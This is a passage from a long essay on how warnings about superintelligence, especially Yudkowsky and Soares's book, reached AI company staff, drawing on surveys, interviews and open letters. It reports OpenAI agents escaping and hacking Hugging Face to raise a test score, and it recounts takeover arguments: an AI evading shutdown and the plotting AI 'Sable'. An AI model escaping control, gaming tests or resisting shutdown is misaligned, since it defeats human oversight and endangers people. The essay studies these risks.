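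Microsoft followed this in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal, describes a code that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The last rule would forbid hacks like the one on Hugging Face, which a model carried out to improve its test score.

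Making a model follow the rule is much harder than writing it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Businesses want software they can control, which makes the code good for sales, but they also want agents that complete their tasks. If competitors' agents finish more work by bending rules, Microsoft will have to decide whether to keep putting human control first.

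### Superintelligence as a company label

Three organisations have used Bostrom's term "superintelligence" in the name of a company, laboratory or team. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would have one goal and one product. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in summer 2025, when Meta's models were behind its competitors' and it was offering some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft was the last of the three to form its team. Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority to humans in nearly every field, fits some of these uses better than others.

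| Organisation | How its leaders use the word | Fit with Bostrom's definition | Their answer to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | The single thing the company exists to build | Close | Keep safety ahead of capability, and sell nothing else in the meantime |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | A personal agent for everyone, and also a self-improving system that could overpower the world | Loose for the first, close for the second | Many agents and laboratories that check one another |
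| Microsoft's superintelligence team | Very capable AI within set limits, often for one field such as medicine | Loose, since a system that excels in one field resembles a chess program | Restrict the system's autonomy and put human control first |

Zuckerberg's essay uses "superintelligence" for both a product and a danger, which makes the product sound historically important and the danger sound ordinary. His examples of what personal agents do include monitoring his sleep and planning recipes for him to bake with his daughter. A few pages later, he describes superintelligence as something that might take power from humanity.

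A company's use of the word "superintelligence" is therefore poor evidence that it accepts Bostrom's warning. Recruitment explains the choice at least as well, because a laboratory that promises superintelligence shows ambitious researchers that it intends to win. Using the word could make an engineer look like a crank in 2014, but by 2025 it was helping companies hire. Bostrom's book probably did much to make the word familiar, but companies could use it without accepting his argument. Suleyman did roughly the reverse, writing about containment while he still considered existential risk a distraction.

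## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and other later books

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its reception is a second test of how a popular book can influence staff at AI companies. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, many engineers regarded the fear of uncontrollable AI as science fiction, but by 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about extinction.

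### From Life 3.0 to AI 2027

Several authors had restated or extended Bostrom's case in the meantime, some of them in long texts that they put online for free.

| Work | Main point | Documented reader at a technology company |
|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* (Max Tegmark, 2017) | Superhuman AI could lead to many different futures, and people should decide which they want | Bill Gates named it alongside *Superintelligence* in his 2023 essay, after leaving Microsoft's board |
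| *Human Compatible* (Stuart Russell, 2019) | A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off | Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in 2020 |
| *The Precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) | The chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is about one in six, and AI is the largest single risk | None |
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | AI could be doing AI research by about 2027, and the American government will have to get involved | None, though Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and thanked Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike for discussions |
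| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) | A month-by-month story in which a company automates its own research, with one ending in which AI kills almost everyone | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter |

Gates and Musk had both recommended *Superintelligence* years earlier, so they are poor evidence that the later books reached anyone new. The two online texts mostly spread ideas from the companies to outsiders. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who had both worked at OpenAI, described what they expected the companies to build.

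### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. As Datta (2026) explains in a review for *Business Standard*, engineers still don't fully understand how the model produces those answers.

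Training a system to do one thing may leave it wanting something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children. People later invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for could hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company similarly can't predict what a model will want once it is far more capable than it was in training.

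They then argue that for almost any goal such a system might have, keeping people alive wouldn't be the best way to achieve it. As Altman had argued in 2015, the system wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. It would have a reason to do so because they would be using resources it needed and might try to stop it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people would probably fail to stop a superintelligent AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders filmed a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in March 2026, one of his staff asked why nobody could just turn the AI off. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not attack while it still needed people to run the power stations, and that it would notice if they were preparing to switch it off. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) describes the exchange in an article on the book.

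The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that nobody would get a second attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. They compare current alignment research to alchemy and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes, in the middle of the book, a story about an AI called Sable, which starts plotting after its makers find a way to run it on many more chips at once. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the story strings together unlikely events, so the whole sequence must be very unlikely. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thezvi answers that Sable tries several plans at once and keeps others in reserve, so it doesn't need every step to work.

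Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same two theses as Bostrom, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, but are far more certain of the outcome than he was. According to thezvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, they give humanity around a 0.5 to 2% chance of survival. Both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but considered it a severe understatement.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for much more than Bostrom, who wanted safety research and collaboration between projects. They want an international halt, with controls on AI chips that might apply to clusters as small as eight. Yudkowsky had already called for governments to be ready to attack illicit data centres, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*. An engineer who accepted Bostrom's conclusion could work on safety at an AI company, whereas accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's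 conclusion means wanting the company to stop.

### Sales and endorsements

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction and number eight for hardcover non-fiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. It also reached number eight in non-fiction on Apple Books, and number two in Britain. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* included it among their best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

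No total sales figure is public for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whereas *Superintelligence* had sold 250,000 copies by 2020. One forum user reported about 5,000 pre-orders before publication. The book's place on a bestseller list shows only how it sold compared with others in the same week. The LessWrong post about the ranking described it as something that "a large part of this community tried really hard to get to happen", so some of the first buyers already agreed with the authors.

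The book's website quotes 23 endorsers. It lists eight under science and academia, five under national security and ten, mostly actors, writers or musicians, under other endorsements. Five of the 23 had held senior posts in the American government or armed forces, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Defense Department's AI centre. Bart Selman, who had described his colleagues' scepticism at the Asilomar meeting in 2009, called the book essential reading.

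The site identifies only three endorsers by their past work at technology companies. Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, Yishan Wong used to run Reddit, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. Another endorser, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, but the site lists only his university post. It lists none of the 23 endorsers as a current leader or employee of a major AI company.

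The best-known people to recommend *Superintelligence* were Musk, Gates and Sam Altman, who were all leading technology companies, advising them or investing in them at the time. Their recommendations are not quite comparable with the endorsements printed for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they appeared in a tweet, a talk and a blog post, while authors and publishers usually ask for the quotations they print. Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to persuade governments, so a retired general's endorsement was more useful to them than a chief executive's. Still, an executive could recommend Bostrom's book in 2014 without harming their company. By 2025, an AI company executive who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book would have been recommending that the company stop its main work.

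Shanahan endorsed the book without agreeing with its title. He said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. MIRI had expected that few of the people who found the danger credible would endorse a book with such a blunt title, and was surprised by how many did.

### What people at AI companies said

Nobody has published figures on how many people inside AI companies have read the book. The evidence consists of individual comments, mostly from people who already worked on AI safety.

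Former OpenAI staff were among the book's strongest supporters. Kokotajlo wrote that he was 70% confident that each reader would one day admit that people should have listened to the authors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, summarised its main points in September 2025 and defended it against a hostile review in *The New York Times*. Shear praised it as a plain account of why the current path is extremely dangerous, but said he disagreed "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky.

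People still working at the companies were more critical. That autumn, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, said in a comment on the LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* that he disagreed with both the book's title and its thesis. An alignment researcher at OpenAI mentioned pre-ordering the book, but thought that radicals often hurt the causes they support. Zach Robinson, a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, attacked the book on Twitter the week it came out.

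These critics took the danger of AI seriously, so the disagreement was mainly about how likely disaster is and what to do about it. The division between former and current staff may be a selection effect. People who think AI companies should stop have a reason to leave, and people who stay have a reason to believe their work can help. Neither group's opinion shows that the book changed anyone's mind.

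### The main objections and the replies

Robinson objected that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is too certain. He cited 2022 estimates by forecasters and AI researchers that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%, and said that treating doom as inevitable doesn't help to solve the problem. thezvi replied that the title only predicts what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, which the authors want to prevent. This answers the charge of fatalism but not that of overconfidence, which thezvi partly accepts. The 2022 estimates are not strong evidence that the risk is low, since they came before most of the recent progress in AI.

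A halt could make sense even if Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that several things would have to go right for a race to superintelligence to end well. Anyone less than 90% sure that all of them will go right accepts more than a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, answered that the book argues for near-certain ruin, not a 10% chance, and that he favoured many smaller measures over relying on one. The dispute then depends on whether smaller measures would reduce the risk much, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

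Joe Carlsmith made a more technical objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He accepts that strange motives would be dangerous in a system that pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can, but he thinks companies don't need to build such a system. He focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people with safety research before anyone builds something much more powerful. In December 2025, after his planned start at Anthropic, he published a talk on the same argument.

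Shear similarly proposed not giving a superintelligence a fixed goal, although he admitted that it is hard to design a system with stable but changeable goals. Yudkowsky replied that designers would still have to specify how the goals may change, and that if they got this wrong, the AI wouldn't let them correct it. He asked Shear to write the design down formally so that he could show how it would fail. Shear's supporters think a system may be safe even if nobody can yet describe it formally, but its safety would be difficult to check in advance.

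Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, gave the fullest version of the case for relying on intermediate AIs. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he recommends the book to general readers but says it skips a crucial step. Even if a superintelligence built in today's world would kill everyone, he argues, companies will have years of experience with powerful AIs before anyone builds one, including AIs that misbehave and some that can do research. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that this experience won't change the outcome, and Shlegeris thinks they barely argue for that assumption.

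One commenter replied that his plan would mean going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Others thought AI helpers would be more useful for negotiating a long pause than for making superintelligence safe in a hurry. But there is some evidence for Shlegeris's side. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, said Yudkowsky had been quite wrong to expect AI to pass quickly from a village idiot's level to Einstein's. AI has spent years in between, which gives researchers time to study and use it.

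Companies may not use that time well. In a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) write that OpenAI's agents began escaping in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company disclosed this only at the end of July. As Shlegeris would expect, people survived this failure and could learn from it, but the delay supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about how companies respond to warnings.

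Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of the evidence readers would expect. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and wrote that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Their complaint is still fair to some extent, because the comparison with evolution shows how training could go wrong but not how often it will. A LessWrong user replied by reposting the essay with corrections inserted, under the title *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*.

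### Reaching people who already know the argument

The leaders of the AI companies had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years before he wrote the book. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) reports that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman has called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's review says that his warnings about the power of AI proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and mentions a young Greg Brockman. If so, Yudkowsky had already influenced these companies, partly by making people want to build the kind of AI he warned about.

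The book had more to offer the thousands of employees who joined later for ordinary engineering jobs, some of whom may have heard of the danger only as a joke about paperclips. But there is no documented case of one of them joining a safety team, opposing a project or resigning mainly because of the book.

In *More Was Possible*, a critical review, Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote mainly for the majority of people, who had never followed debates about AI safety. According to Scott Alexander's review, more moderate campaigners speak carefully to stay on good terms with industry and government, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of careful messages and might demand action if somebody stated the case bluntly.

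The book could therefore affect companies through politicians. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, two months before Sanders's conversation with the authors. *Today might be my last birthday*, by a campaigner on AI risk, says the book's endorsements make it easier to get officials to listen, but also credits the 2023 statement and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize. A MIRI employee conceded in an online discussion that *AI 2027* had so far had more visible impact than the book.

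In September 2026, the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). Zeteo's editor introduced it by noting that several AI researchers and executives had said in the previous week that AI might kill everyone within a decade. In this case, warnings from people in the industry brought attention to Soares.

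## What surveys and interviews of researchers and staff show

Most of the people in the cases so far were founders, executives or employees who chose to speak in public, and their colleagues may think differently. Surveys and interviews can reach people who have never signed a letter or given a talk. Signatures are a poor substitute, because people can sign the same letter for different reasons. *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked experts why they had signed that year's letter calling for a pause, and they described quite different dangers, some in the far future and others already present.

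Researchers have surveyed thousands of academics about AI, but very few studies have reached the staff of frontier AI companies. The most informative of these studies includes eleven current or former employees.

### Talk of self-improving AI inside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at a start-up, large technology companies or non-profit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was about AI systems that can do AI research and so might lead to the intelligence explosion that Good described.

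The interviewers asked whether participants, their colleagues or other teams regularly talked about self-improving AI, and whether they were worried or excited. They also tried to find out whether people treated it as a thought experiment or as serious planning. Every participant at a frontier company said that people at work regularly discussed it and that their company encouraged this. One was impressed that the leaders raised the worries themselves. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in general AI took part.

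If these seven people are typical, a subject that could make an engineer look foolish in 2014 had become an ordinary topic for company researchers by 2025.

Regular discussion doesn't necessarily show worry. Frontier companies want AI to do AI research, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, so its staff would have to discuss the subject even if nobody feared it. Field and colleagues don't say how many teams were worried and how many were excited. The researcher who praised the leaders' openness expected change to be gradual, and disliked the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start to work.

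The answers about risk are better evidence of worry. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants feared that it would make other dangers from AI worse, and in 17 they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. Only three raised the conflict between safety and commercial pressure, which outside critics stress heavily. These figures cover all participants, including the academics.

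### Why company researchers and academics differ

The academics described a different atmosphere. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Another said that people who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher suspected that academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding.

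They also disagreed about the technology. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through small improvements, whereas academics more often thought it would take new ideas. One doctoral student argued that a model can produce plenty of modest ideas but not the rare one that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance.

Participants offered several explanations for the gap. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, and which sceptical arguments from that time turned out to be false. Company researchers also said that academics who believe strongly in advanced AI often leave to join the companies. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

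Universities have their own bias towards criticism. One professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough about it. But not every academic was a sceptic, since the same professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

These explanations include progress in AI, hiring and commercial interest, but not books. The interviewers asked whether participants had read *AI 2027* but don't report how many had.

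The culture of Silicon Valley may affect interest in AI safety as much as working for a company does. A professor in China told the interviewers that AI companies there concentrate on applications and want to make money, and that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible.

### How much seven interviews can show

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as the intelligence explosion, and eight through conference workshops, including a workshop on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, some of them from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and paid for the study. The interviewers were therefore unlikely to meet many people with no interest in self-improving AI, though they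 asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which may have offset this a little.

Even a random sample of seven would leave a lot of uncertainty. If only 65% of researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed self-improving AI, the chance that seven picked at random would all do so is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. A unanimous answer is therefore just about compatible with a third of company researchers not regularly discussing it. All seven were also research scientists, so their answers are little evidence about the engineers, salespeople and managers at the same companies.

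Working alone, Severin Field identified the themes in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. Nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. This is more of a problem for the counts of particular worries than for the simple question of whether people discuss the subject at work.

Later reporting supports the claim that they do. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described discussing AI's dangers in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and at private dinners. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. When an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying."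 Reporters writing about worried staff look for such people, but this message was written at the time and wasn't addressed to the public. An accident had also made these conversations more urgent, as one would expect if the progress of AI drives concern.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" is a much broader group than researchers at frontier companies, and a safety concern may be about a faulty product rather than superintelligence. Still, talking about a future danger may be easier than objecting to a colleague's project. An employee could easily discuss self-improving AI over lunch and then say nothing when a manager wants to release a model early.

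### Why 78% and 3% can both be true

Two surveys of the wider research community seem to contradict each other. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, 78% of whom agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers for the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk.

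Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth of them replied. Most of the people emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but Field also wrote to doctoral students, some personal contacts, and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the question about the greatest worry, and they sorted those answers by hand into 51 categories.

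Field's statement is easy to agree with, since a respondent need only think that people who build AI should keep catastrophe in mind. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 42% that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Because 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that the risk is overstated. These views are compatible, but quoting only the 78% makes respondents seem much more alarmed than they were.

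The UCL question has the opposite weakness, because it records only each person's strongest worry. A researcher who is almost certain that AI will spread false information, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction, could agree with Field's statement but tell the UCL team that misinformation was the greatest worry. If everyone thought this way, 100% would consider catastrophe a legitimate concern and nobody would put it first.

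The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team categorised the answers. They put 3.4% under existential risk, but also 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% under human disempowerment. Together these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, and probably less, because an answer could fall into up to three categories. The largest category, malicious use by people, had 10.6%.

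Combining related answers makes other worries look larger too, however. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, presents the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a corrective to talk of extinction, but concedes that more than the headline 3% worried about controlling advanced AI. Few researchers put loss of control first in 2024, but more did than that figure suggests.

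Among researchers who thought general AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. AI has advanced a great deal since the summer of 2024, so the same researchers might well answer differently now.

### Industry is not the same as the frontier companies

About 16% of Field's respondents, at most 18 people, worked in industry, and they could have worked for any firm that uses AI. Their average agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Industry respondents were thus the least worried group, although in the interviews, company researchers took self-improving AI most seriously.

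The UCL survey has many more respondents from outside universities, but industry and government together make up 23% of its sample. According to Karanam, researchers in industry were about as likely as academics to name existential risk. They were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI risks, and to name hype as their greatest concern (7% against 4%).

Working in industry therefore doesn't seem to make people more worried about extinction. The difference Field and colleagues found was between universities and a handful of companies trying to build general AI. An engineer who uses machine learning to detect fraud at a bank counts as industry in a survey, but has no more reason than a professor to discuss an intelligence explosion at work.

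### The AI Impacts surveys and their critics

The surveys that journalists and campaigners have quoted most often are a series by AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace, who led LessWrong readers through *Superintelligence* in 2014, has run the survey four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in a journal, and 2,778 took part.

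According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the best-known question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents received a version limited to the next hundred years, and others received one about people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

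These differences show how unsteady the estimates are. In the 2022 survey, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about losing control (Fortune, 2026). Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts gives the versions to different people, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result, but mentioning a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine.

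The way a survey asks for a probability may matter even more. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their estimate in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that her respondents had such tiny probabilities in mind, because many answered 10% or more.

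Critics also object to AI Impacts, the group behind the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that the group has received money from effective altruist funders, which led some researchers to suspect that the movement had influenced the questions. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think this treats AI researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain they are and how much they disagree.

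Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide to take part because they feared extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Grace's most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm about something they had barely considered. Grace admits that the forecasts are unreliable and that some respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

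Grace also criticises the UCL survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4%, against 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey, including people whose answers they did not use. AI Impacts paid its respondents and compared them with people who hadn't replied, while the UCL team offered no payment. Grace's sample is therefore probably better, but the UCL question is better at showing what researchers worry about when nobody has suggested an answer.

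AI Impacts asked its questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the median for the general question had risen from 5% to 10% in a year. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 by the end of 2024. But when AI Impacts asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be automated, the date was 2098.

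The later estimates fit the view that progress in AI makes researchers more concerned, but they are weak evidence about company staff. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so its surveys probably underrepresent their staff, and increasingly so.

In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI, much as the UCL respondents had two years earlier.

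### Which readings convince researchers

Field's survey also provides some evidence about whether experts had read *Superintelligence*. Instrumental convergence is one of the two theses behind the book's argument. In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. So about ten years after Bostrom's book came out, most of these experts either had not read it or did not remember its term for one of its main arguments. However, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some accepted the idea without knowing the term.

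Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risk. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety fellowship's members would produce some correlation by themselves, since they knew the terms and were worried.

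An experiment within the survey avoids this problem. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and asked them to rate the same nine statements before and after reading it:

- **An excerpt by Stuart Russell.** It summarises the case for worrying about alignment.
- **Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.** It is an older warning that deals largely with other technologies.
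- **Part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.** It presents a vivid story set in the near future.
- **A news article from *Wired*.** It served as the comparison, because it concerns the misuse of AI and doesn't mention general AI or extinction.

Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small for Field to rule out chance, and the texts about catastrophe did not clearly raise it more than the news article did. When asked what was wrong with their text, one participant compared its projections to those in Kurzweil's books, and another said that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph.

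This is weak evidence that reading has no effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. Participants also read for less than five minutes. A book gives its author much more time to answer objections, and readers may change their minds months later, after a new AI system has made the argument seem more realistic.

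In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns studied how convincing machine learning researchers found different readings on AI safety. According to Field's summary, participants preferred texts aimed at people like them, which were usually written by other machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical. Russell's success in Field's experiment fits this pattern, because he is a well-known AI researcher.

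*Superintelligence*, a long and philosophical book by someone outside their field, is almost the opposite of what these researchers liked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, fits their preferences much better. This supports Olah's belief that a technical paper by respected colleagues could make safety acceptable at Google Brain. But researchers may prefer such texts partly because accepting them requires less of the reader.

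### Asking the staff directly

A few projects have spoken directly to the staff of AI companies. In 2024 the American firm Gladstone AI published a report for the State Department on the dangers of advanced AI, based partly on conversations with laboratory employees. According to Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps*, these employees worried that their companies gave safety too little priority and had incentives to take risks. They also feared losing influence if they spoke out. These private complaints show that some laboratory employees had such worries, but not how common the worries were.

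Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the 12 interviews that Palisade had published by the autumn. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her too, because the laboratory pays her.

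The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, has tried to reach a wider group by inviting any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer an anonymous survey about concerns at work, obstacles to raising them and how the company deals with them. It promised a report but had apparently not published any results by early December 2026. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer, so it may be hard to compare the companies. Employees with a complaint also have the most reason to take part.

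The table shows how little the main studies reveal about company staff.

| Study | People who answered | Company staff among them | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 25 | Seven current and four former employees of frontier companies | Papers, workshops and personal networks |
| Field | 111 | At most 18 people in industry of any kind | Mostly by email; about 10% replied |
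| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | About 980 people in industry or government | By email; about 4% gave usable answers |
| AI Impacts' latest survey, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 | Frontier staff probably underrepresented | By email; about 10% replied |
| Palisade's interviews, as reported by SMARTmania | 12 published | All current or former staff of three companies | Palisade's own contacts |

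Nobody appears to have published a poll asking a representative sample of staff at any frontier company, or of ordinary technology workers, about losing control of AI. Such a poll could ask whether people agree with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year. Nobody knows whether the engineers who maintain Google's search engine or Meta's advertising system would answer more like the voters or the students.

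## Staff letters and resignations, 2024 to 2026

There is no representative poll of AI company staff, so the best public record of their views is what they have signed and what they said when leaving. Employees of the leading companies published three well-known open letters between June 2024 and July 2026. Only the latest, *Pacing the Frontier*, was mainly about losing control of AI.

| Letter | What the signers wanted | Who signed | Risk to the signers |
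|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Freedom to criticise their employers over the risks of AI | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | High, because of confidentiality agreements and possible retaliation |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | No military use of their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing without human oversight | More than 220 people from Google and OpenAI, in an early count | Moderate, because their employers might want the contracts |
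| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in building tools to slow automated AI development if needed | 1,134 people on the first day, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Low where the employer supported the letter, higher elsewhere |

### Freedom to criticise an employer

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote online that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, another AI developer, so he objected to OpenAI's approach rather than to all AI development.

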